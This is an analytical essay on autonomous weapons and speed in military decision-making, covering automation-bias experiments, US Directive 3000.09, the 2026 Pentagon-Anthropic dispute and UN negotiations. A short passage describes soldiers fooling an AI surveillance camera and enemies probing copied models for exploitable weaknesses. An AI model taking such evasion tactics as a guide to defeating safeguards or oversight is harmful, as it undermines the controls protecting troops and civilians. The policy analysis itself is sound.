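Most calls for automation are based on the simple loop. John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, described "hyperwar" for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) as conflict in which human decisions almost disappear from the loop and a full cycle takes almost no time. According to NSI's summary of a later talk, Allen said that moving quickly through the loop should be critical to American strategy. General James Cartwright had expressed the idea before the word "hyperwar" existed, forecasting in 2007 that future decision cycles would last microseconds (quoted in Simonetti and Tripodi, *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, 2020).

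A numerical example illustrates the basic argument. Suppose two armies have the same sensors and missiles, and each deals with one target at a time. Finding and tracking a target takes two seconds, and launching takes one. The cautious army also waits 20 seconds for an officer's approval, while the automated army does not. The cautious army can launch every 23 seconds and the automated army every three, so the automated army launches seven missiles before its opponent launches one. Some of those missiles may hit the cautious army's launchers before its officer has approved a launch.

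*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) predicts that each side will use its system to try to "turn inside" the other's OODA loop. Each success would increase the pressure to hand more work to the machine, until the human was only a "killswitch operator" watching a weapon that is always on. Fear that the other side will do this first could be enough to make an army do it, even if it doesn't want to.

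Feldman and colleagues compare such a war with unarmed combat. Two fighters circle and assess each other, then strike and block by trained reflex, because a fighter who stops to think gets hit. On this view, people could continue to do the assessing for some time while machines did the striking and blocking. Navies already divide the work between people and Phalanx in much the same way.

Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, argue that a human step will stop working even if armies formally keep it. They expect sensors and drones to produce more decisions than people can make, creating a queue that officers will find ways to clear. Officers may approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine proposes, or change its settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them.

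Suppose software recommends 600 targets an hour and a proper check of each takes two minutes. The checks would take 1,200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 20 officers full time. An officer working alone would have six seconds for each target.

Hill and Gerras's real example is Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required. If so, the commanders chose that standard and could have raised it.

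The bottleneck argument is strongest when the enemy determines how much time there is to decide. A ship's crew with a missile 50 seconds away can't wait for a queue of approvals to clear. But a commander choosing which headquarters or bridges to bomb can usually leave some until the next day, and so has partial control over the length of the queue. Hill and Gerras have in mind a large war between well-equipped armies, which would bring many more decisions that can't wait. They are probably right that approval would become a formality for many of those decisions, but it doesn't follow that armies should remove it from the rest.

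### Fast decisions from a wrong picture

In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by NATO's air power centre, Daniels (2021) objects to treating speed as the main measure of a good decision. He doubts that an enemy makes decisions the way one's own side does, which makes "outpacing" the enemy's loop a vague aim. A quick decision can also be poor or badly timed. A loop that describes two pilots may not describe an army, where thousands of people work at different speeds and one person may start from another's mistaken report.

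The trade-off between speed and quality depends on numbers that a commander may not know. Suppose each army in the example has 20 missiles and sets out three decoys for every real launcher. The automated army's software cannot tell decoys from launchers. The cautious army's officer spends the 20 seconds looking for heat and tyre tracks, and judges nine objects in ten correctly. Of every 80 objects, 20 are real launchers and 60 are decoys, so the officer approves 18 launchers and six decoys.

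The automated army uses up its missiles in one minute and destroys five real launchers. The cautious army destroys 15, but takes about 25 minutes because its officer spends most of that time rejecting decoys. If the cautious army started with only six launchers, it has almost certainly lost before its more careful targeting can help. If it started with 100, it still has 95, and the automated army has wasted its missiles.

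Enemies will work hard to deceive the machine. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, recalls that US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Decoys fool people too, but most sentries would be suspicious of a moving box. Feldman and colleagues add that armies may build many weapons on the same few models. An enemy who obtains a copy of a model can search it for weaknesses at leisure, and a trick that fools one weapon may then fool all of them.

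Raska worries about a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability each reinterpret the same event. The commander may see a tidy map without knowing which parts are based on a good radar track and which on a guess. Johnson argues more generally that automation helps most where information is good and the judgements are fairly predictable. Navies accepted Phalanx under roughly those conditions, which are rare in the rest of war, where the enemy reacts to whatever the machine does.

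### Following a decision and answering for it

Even a correct decision can leave a commander worse off if nobody understands the reasons for it. Suppose software moves a brigade's artillery from a northern river crossing to a southern one. An hour later, a prisoner says that the enemy's bridging unit has gone north. If the staff know that the software moved the guns because bridging equipment had appeared in the south, they can see that the prisoner's story undermines the move. If the software reacted to a pattern in thousands of radio signals that nobody can describe, they cannot tell whether the story matters, so they can obey the software or overrule it but cannot correct it.

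The same gap makes it harder to answer for the decision afterwards. Feldman and colleagues point out that orders, procedures and other people's judgements lead up to a soldier's first shot. They expect people to understand most attacks at machine speed only in hindsight, if at all, and want weapons to record which inputs led to which action. The Patriot accidents showed that keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake either.

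Simonetti and Tripodi expect machines to take over much of the observing, orienting and acting, while a person keeps the decision. This division fits badly with Boyd's fuller theory, because someone who receives a finished picture from a machine has little left to decide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in roughly that position.

They warn more convincingly that commanders will lose decisions to their own superiors. Western armies teach "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to choose how to achieve it. Helmuth von Moltke encouraged this in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when no general could direct a vast battlefield in detail. A general who can watch a platoon on a screen may be tempted to direct it. Simonetti and Tripodi write that in Afghanistan the commander of the whole theatre often had to approve a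 target, even for an attack by a squad or platoon.

This complicates the idea that commanders resist automation to keep control. When headquarters writes a weapon's firing rules, control over when to fire passes from the captain on the spot to headquarters. A senior officer who distrusts subordinates' judgement might prefer a weapon that does exactly what its settings specify. Reluctance to automate should therefore be stronger among the officers who use the weapons than among those who set the rules, although none of these writers tests that.

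### Two automated forces

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. One navy programs its boats to switch on their missile-guidance radar when a foreign boat comes within five miles. The other programs its boats to treat such a radar as an attack and shoot. A current brings two opposing boats within five miles of each other, the first navy's boat switches on its radar, and two seconds later the other boat fires a missile. Both boats operated as programmed, but neither government wanted a fight. An officer who needs 30 seconds to notice and pick up a telephone can't prevent the first exchange of fire, and probably can't prevent the second.

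Simonetti and Tripodi use the term "flash war" for fighting at this speed. Daniels cites a wargame, reported in 2020 by the American research organisation RAND, in which the speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation and weakened deterrence. The machines also struggled to respond as people might when the other side signalled that it wanted to de-escalate.

Johnson explains the danger with an idea from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents. In a "tightly coupled" system, a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. The loss of the F/A-18 near Karbala was a small example, if John Hawley is right that an order meant only to ready the launchers caused a launch. Johnson doubts that armies can contain such effects by automating only small tactical decisions, because a small clash can have large political consequences.

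This is the most serious objection to automated decisions, but it has the least evidence behind it. A wargame records what its designers and players find plausible, and cannot show how often the same thing would happen at sea. People also escalate when they make the decisions themselves, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Engineers could program the boats to show restraint, for example by backing away and calling for instructions before shooting. But backing away takes time, and a navy that expects the other side to shoot first has a reason to leave that rule out.

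### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

Theorists can describe what officers ought to fear, and researchers have begun to measure how people actually behave when a machine offers them advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with some features hidden and either seven or ten seconds to answer.

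After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching depended on the participant's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The effect is modest, and switching is not the same as automation bias, because switching to a correct answer is good use of advice.

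Another doubt is that participants may have been guessing, which would give them good reason to listen to an adviser. They got an average of 2.65 practice rounds out of five right, when tossing a coin would have given them 2.5.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Of 529 cadets on a compulsory course, 236 took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To look for automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

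| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

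The adjusted figures control for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it. The margins of error, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap.

These figures understate the gap between the cadets and the public in one respect. Because there were only two possible answers, only participants who started with the right answer could switch to the wrong one. If the cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, about 77 of every 100 answers were right before the advice, and wrong advice changed about eight of those, or one in nine. For the public, it changed about 18 of 52 right answers, or one in three.

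But the practice scores suggest that the cadets may have resisted bad advice because they could tell the aircraft apart. This is a simpler explanation than the one Kahn and colleagues prefer, that military education teaches cadets when to trust a machine. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for differences in skill, since five rounds with two possible answers are a rough measure of it. In the same analysis, a participant's background in AI made no detectable difference to the errors. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove what caused the gap. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and the public came from nine countries.

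The cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was human made little difference. They were more enthusiastic than the public about the benefits of AI but less convinced that it is more accurate than people.

In most of the rounds counted as rejections of correct advice in the last row of the table, cadets seem to have kept an answer that the AI had confirmed. The row is therefore probably not evidence that cadets are as prone as anyone to "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine. Four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received it about 524 times. The 516 rounds in the analysis must therefore include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice was right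 in about half, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 of these as rejections. But the cadets usually had the right answer already, so correct advice would usually have agreed with them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, measured attitudes. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow published a survey of how American cadets see future war. In 2025 he published a conjoint experiment within the US military, in which participants judged descriptions whose features varied at random, so that he could work out which features affected their judgments. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

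### From a survey to a battle

These results are better evidence about how people treat advice than about how they would fight. Nobody in the aircraft experiments was tired, frightened or responsible for a death. The time limit was realistic enough, since Patriot crews have sometimes had only seconds, but a wrong answer had no consequences for the participant.

The advice was also wrong about half the time, which is far worse than any army would accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has seen software get the first 10,000 tracks right has little reason to check the next one closely. Cadets who resist bad advice in a 12-minute survey may therefore do worse after six months with a good system, much as Patriot crews did after the Army had trained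 them to trust theirs. The experiment also did not cover mistakes of omission, where an operator does nothing because the machine gives no warning.

Procedures can matter more than individual psychology. If an army orders its crews to act on the software's classification, even a sceptical operator will fire. Kahn and colleagues make this point themselves and suggest that researchers study teams as well as individuals.

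Their use of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion is less convincing. They write that Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. But Aegis had only recorded the correct data and had not identified the aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject.

The main limitation of both aircraft experiments for studying control is that participants always made the final decision. To test whether officers dislike giving up decisions, researchers would have to offer them a machine that identifies aircraft as well as they do, then ask whether it may fire without them. If the officers refused, poor identification could not be the reason. The participants would also need command experience, which cadets lack because they have not yet led a platoon.

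### A delayed update and an hour's wait

Evidence from real operations is more limited. A Navy officer interviewed by Steckler said that in 2024, while US warships were shooting down Houthi missiles and drones off Yemen, one ship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update. The officer said the captain was unsure about using the AI system in combat. Steckler blames the captain's hesitation on a lack of doctrine and training.

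The captain's navy accepted new software during a war. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) reported that the Navy and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin had studied every engagement since October 2023 and sent software updates to destroyers based on what they found. By January 2025, forces in the Red Sea had used a rapid update system 55 times in 15 months, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Neither article describes these as AI updates.

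One captain in one anonymous interview is limited evidence, and Steckler does not explain what the software did. If it only sorted maintenance records, the story has little to do with weapons. If it helped to classify tracks, the delay was reasonable, because the crew knew how the old software behaved, including its mistakes, and would have had to learn the new software with missiles coming in. The captain may have been protecting the crew's orientation, in Boyd's sense, more than personal authority.

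How long aircrew wait for permission to attack is better evidence about control. Pilots told Steckler that waits were about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Human reaction times did not change between the two wars, and Steckler attributes the longer waits to more restrictive rules. Crews who were defending themselves could fire without waiting.

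When human clearance to strike is slow, automating the other steps in the kill chain shortens an attack only slightly. Suppose software cuts the time to find and track a target from ten minutes to one. If clearance takes five minutes, the whole attack shrinks from 15 minutes to six. If clearance takes an hour, it shrinks from 70 minutes to 61. Advocates of hyperwar could fairly cite this as proof that the human step is the bottleneck. But commanders in Afghanistan accepted the delay because they wanted a senior person to consider who else might be hit, and the Taliban could seldom take advantage of an hour's wait. They would hardly have accepted the same delay for a ship under missile attack.

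### Ray Ramos's mistaken order

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. As he tells it in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), his men were 20 hours into a firefight that would last 27. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

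His sources may have been less independent than they seemed. Snipers who expect the enemy to be closing in are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy, and a machine-gun team that hears the snipers' report is more likely to agree with it. The Patriot crews near Karbala had misled one another in a similar way.

Ramos thinks AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions, but he does not want it to make the decision. He writes that soldiers use context and behaviour to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, whereas a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He does not believe more data or computing power will eliminate this difference.

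Ramos's own story only weakly supports that view, because he was an experienced leader with elite soldiers, air support and good communications, and he still misjudged the context. He does not show that software would have done worse, and better systems could disprove his claim that machines can never acquire this kind of judgement. His readiness to take responsibility is a different kind of reason, because it would still count if software became more accurate than he was.

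Yet Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, even though somebody would have to answer for a mistaken attack there too. He therefore seems to judge where a machine may fire by how hard it is to identify targets, and he sees responsibility as a further reason to keep it from firing in a crowded street.

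## The United States' rule on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Officers such as Ray Ramos have views on where a machine may fire, but the Pentagon decides which weapons they get. Since November 2012 it has made those decisions partly under Directive 3000.09, the source of the usual definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though many people believe it does one or the other.

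People have misread the directive since it was issued. In *US killer robot policy*, ICRAC, a group that campaigns for arms control of robots, complained that some readers took it as a promise that a person would always decide when a robot kills, and others as a ten-year moratorium. The directive contained no ban, but the moratorium idea may have come from a clause in the original Department of Defense text that said the directive would lapse in November 2022 unless renewed.

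### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement has hardly changed since 2012. Designers must ensure that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. It also quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

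Suppose a commander sends 12 drones into a valley that civilians have left, with orders to attack any tank they find within an area of 20 square kilometres over the next two hours. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but the commander has judged that the valley contains enemy tanks and little else that looks like a tank, and that no friendly tanks will arrive in that time. Those judgements could be enough to satisfy the directive. If the same drones were going to a town full of lorries and building machinery, senior officials might insist that an operator approve each attack. The directive does not give officials a formula for distinguishing the two cases.

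Even the Pentagon has described its rule inaccurately. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, reports that an unnamed official said in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such rule, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) states that the requirement for human judgment does not mean a human in the loop. The official may have described actual practice correctly, but the Pentagon could change that practice without amending the directive.

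### Which weapons need senior approval

Most weapons with some autonomy go through ordinary procurement. The rest need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research the first time and the head of procurement the second. The table applies the 2023 rules to some typical uses.

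| Weapon and use | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a ship the crew has chosen | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Supervised automatic gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No, but it was needed before 2023 |
| Drone that finds enemy radars by itself and jams them | No, because jamming is non-lethal |
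| Automatic gun that picks out and shoots intruders at a base | Yes, because the targets are people |
| Missile that searches for any destroyer of a given class | Yes |
| Missile that searches for launchers on land, such as LOCAAS | Yes |
| Sea mine | The directive does not apply |

The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, such as missiles, drones and boats. A weapon that chooses people as targets is not forbidden, but it needs the three approvals. A weapon with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode also needs them, even if crews normally leave the autonomous mode off.

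The directive covers use as well as purchase. A regional commander whose troops have an automatic gun for defending a base may not send it out to hunt for targets without another review by the three officials. The rule therefore limits commanders who might want to give weapons more autonomy than officials in Washington do. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

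### What testing must show

Before a weapon reaches the forces, testers must try its hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. They must look for "emergent" behaviour, which nobody designed and which appears only when a system's parts interact with each other or their surroundings. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. The three officials must also confirm that operators can understand the controls, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and that somebody will watch for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail.

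The Department of Defense added the limit on area in 2023. The limit addresses the danger of large search areas, a danger that was a reason against LOCAAS and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile.

The directive sets no permitted error rate. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Under its definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. Somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and that choice greatly affects the cost of testing.

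Suppose the officials will accept one wrong target in every 100 attacks. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance of 300 test attacks without a mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Completing 300 without a mistake therefore gives testers roughly 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower. Even so, a force that launched 1,000 of these weapons might hit almost ten wrong targets. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test attacks without a mistake, each against a realistic mixture of enemy, friendly and civilian objects.

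These calculations hold only if the tests resemble the war. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that this is a bigger problem for software that learns from examples than for older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot, whose programmers wrote explicit rules. For example, it says software trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do worse on Russian or German landscapes, without warning its users. The difference is real, but Patriot's explicit rules also failed when crews took the system from tests to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

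If a new software version's algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from what the officials approved, the weapon has to go through both reviews again. The directive also doesn't define "substantially", which would matter to a manufacturer that retrained its target-recognition software every month.

### What changed in 2023

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original policy, calls the 2023 version its first major update (Scharre 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY*). But Horowitz, whose office wrote the new version, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. A comparison of the two texts mostly supports Horowitz's view.

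The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. It also set up a working group to advise the services and support the three officials. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version imposed no major new limits and turned a vague process into one that people could follow.

Some rules became looser. The exemption for defensive weapons now covers guns and missiles that protect uncrewed vehicles, and those that defend a base from another location over a network. The drafters also removed a 2012 passage requiring that semi-autonomous armed drones be designed not to start choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. This matters because jamming the link is the obvious way to fight a drone. But the passage was probably only a condition for skipping the senior review, and a drone designed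 to choose its own targets after losing contact would still need that review today.

A change to the waiver is also less alarming than it looks. The 2012 version did not let the deputy secretary waive the legal review of a weapon. The 2023 version drops this exception, but another paragraph, which the waiver does not mention, still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

Other rules became stricter. Besides the limit on area, reviewers must now check that a weapon's design and the plan for using it take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The drafters replaced "human operator" with "operator" in several places, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow software to supervise software.

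Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy, and considered it an inadequate response to the dangers. It objects to the policy's whole approach, which is to review these weapons one at a time rather than ban them as unacceptable.

### What is known about the reviews

No weapon is publicly known to have passed or failed the senior review. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. As of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed a lethal autonomous weapon or was developing one.

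There are at least three possible explanations for this. The services may never have proposed such a weapon, because they did not want one or expected to be refused. They may have avoided the review by adding an operator to their designs. Or the officials may have approved weapons in secret. Either of the first two would mean real restraint, but the third would mean there has been much less restraint than outsiders suppose.

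Members of Congress should now know more than the public does, because two laws require the Pentagon to report to Congress and neither requires it to publish anything. The first, for the 2025 budget year, requires an annual report to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The second, for the following year, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

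### The quarrel with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that "frontier" AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were not yet reliable enough to power them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

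The Pentagon's public reply was mostly about authority. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but that Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military".

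By their own accounts, Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the armed forces should not put Claude in charge of an autonomous weapon for now. They disagreed about who had the right to rule it out. The Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model in this way. The dispute is therefore little evidence of how reliable the Pentagon thinks these models are. Amodei's judgement also leaves open whether simpler software, trained only to recognise tanks, would be good enough.

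It is better evidence of how strongly officials guard their authority. That does not necessarily count against automation, because a weapon that follows headquarters' settings may leave decisions with the chain of command, unlike a supplier's veto.

### Doctrine, a deadline and a new command

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it and NDTV carried the report. A new chapter on the future describes current systems as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. It predicts a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

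In the terms used here, this would move the human from in the loop to on the loop, and possibly out of it. But the chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

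The forecast still matters because military planners and manufacturers prepare for the war that doctrine describes. It also adopts the argument from speed that advocates of hyperwar have made for years, without answering the objections to it. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide any.

On 5 June President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for faster adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition. Under the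 memorandum, no company may be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's approval. This provision seems to respond to the quarrel with Anthropic.

The Pentagon missed the deadline. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post article summarised in Russian in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"). No public sign of one appears to have emerged by early December either, so the 2023 directive seems to remain in force. By law the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and explain it, so a revision is unlikely to have stayed secret for long.

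Congress may act first. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved the rules. NOTUS points out that the bill does not define that judgement. A law would at least prevent the Pentagon from dropping the phrase on its own.

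Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. The rule would exempt defences against fast attacks and let commanders obtain waivers. A fixed number is easier to check than "appropriate", but the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado may have had a minute. They lacked independent evidence about the aircraft, and looking at the same symbol for five seconds would not have provided it.

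On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and want the command to begin operating by 1 October. A full combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

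The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", although its name suggests weapons that choose their own targets. Most armed drones are unmanned but have a person choosing their targets, so the command could fully achieve its mission without fielding one autonomous weapon. It would still give supporters of uncrewed weapons their first powerful organisation inside the Pentagon.

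The Pentagon has few people to apply its principles for AI. In October GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including some that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But an autonomous weapon with no plan for monitoring should fail the senior review if the reviewers apply the directive as written.

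### Britain and the United Nations

British officials are having a similar argument. Some were considering whether to drop a requirement that people always choose the targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One of them said Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

The published British wording is looser than that debate implies. The Cove, a professional development website for Australian soldiers, quotes British guidance from November 2024 that calls for "appropriate human oversight", within a wider policy of meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". That seems about as flexible as the American phrase. If British officials do require a person to choose every target, their practice is stricter than the wording, and they could relax it without much redrafting.

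An argument based on what adversaries care about is also incomplete, because Britain has much less reason to copy an enemy's autonomous weapons if they waste their warheads on decoys than if they hit the right targets. Britain might also have trouble finding out how well the weapons it had bought chose their targets. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody could compare the mistakes of machines with those of people. The ministry does not appear to have announced a decision.

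At the United Nations, the American government has resisted rules that resemble its own. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that American and Russian diplomats had requirements removed from the draft text in the last hours before governments agreed it on 4 September. The requirements were that autonomous weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", and that a person check any target chosen by AI before an attack. The article, like RTVI's, relies on the Washington Post.

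The first of these deletions is odd, because Directive 3000.09 already requires American weapons to function as anticipated and testers to establish their reliability. The most likely explanation is that the US government objects to other governments setting the standard. Trump told the UN later that month that the United States rejected any globalist scheme for controlling AI. The second deletion is consistent with American policy, which has never required a person to check each target.

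The draft is advisory but could lead to a binding treaty, according to RTVI. A conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November was due to discuss whether to give the work a formal mandate and turn the draft into a full agreement.

### Did the directive cause the restraint?

The directive seems mostly to have recorded what the armed forces already preferred. Before it was issued in 2012, the Navy had withdrawn its Tomahawk anti-ship missile in 1994, Pentagon leaders had turned down LOCAAS, and the Air Force had taken away the Patriot crews' freedom to fire in 2003. The weapons exempted from the directive were largely those already in service, such as homing missiles and automatic defences for ships and bases. Its drafters required special approval for the kind of weapon that commanders had been turning down.

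A rule that begins as a record of existing practice can still influence how weapons are designed. An engineer might be able to design a missile either to choose its own targets or to include a data link and a button for an operator. The first version needs two rounds of approval by three very busy senior Pentagon officials, while the second needs none. Many engineers would add the button to avoid the approvals, whatever they thought about autonomy.

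Misreading the directive may have had a similar effect. Horowitz said that one aim of the 2023 revision was a common understanding of it "both inside and outside the Pentagon", which suggests that some people inside had misunderstood it. An officer who believes that autonomous weapons are forbidden will not propose one, so the effect will not appear in review records.

There is little sign, though, that the senior review has been a major cause of delay. In a memorandum on speeding up the purchase and use of anti-drone defences, the Pentagon named four causes of delay: permission to operate the systems, radio frequencies, weapons-safety reviews and legal reviews (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*). The list does not include the review of autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence about offensive weapons,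 because most anti-drone defences are exempt from that review.

The use of waivers is better evidence of whether the directive has held back demand from the field. Since 2012, commanders who urgently needed an autonomous weapon have been able to request a waiver of the full review. The United States has fought in several wars since then, but no waiver is publicly known. Congress has required notice of waivers only since the law for the 2026 budget year, so earlier ones could have stayed secret. But if the directive had been holding back strong demand, some commander would probably have complained publicly by now.

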